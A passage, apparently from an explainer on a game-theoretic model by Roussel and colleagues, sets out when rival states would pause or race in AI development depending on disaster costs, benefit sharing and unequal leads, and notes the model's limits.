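| Equal rivals, winner takes all (W = 1) | C above 0.76 | C above 2.16 |
| Equal rivals, loser keeps half (W = 0.5) | always | C above 0.58 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning, W = 1 | always | always |
| That leader's follower | C above 2.10 | C above 4.58 |

Roussel and colleagues describe a "world of trust" in which each state would pause if it expected the other to pause, and would race otherwise. Equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race are in this world when a disaster would be one and a half times as bad as winning would be good. Verification could therefore determine whether they race, although the model doesn't include it. Sharing the benefits also helps, because when W is 0.5, the risk of the same disaster makes both states pause whatever the other does.

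An unequal race is harder to stop. At the same value of C, the leader would pause but the follower would race to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. The follower might accept a pause if the leader first handed over some of its advantage, such as chips, but the leader would then have to trust the follower not to use them to race.

The model has two players who choose once, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a longer game could turn out differently. States might pause for a while and then race once further safety work brought little benefit. The model also lets players only race or pause. A real follower that rejected a pause could try to steal the leader's AI model or sabotage its data centres, and a leader that expected this would be less willing to pause.
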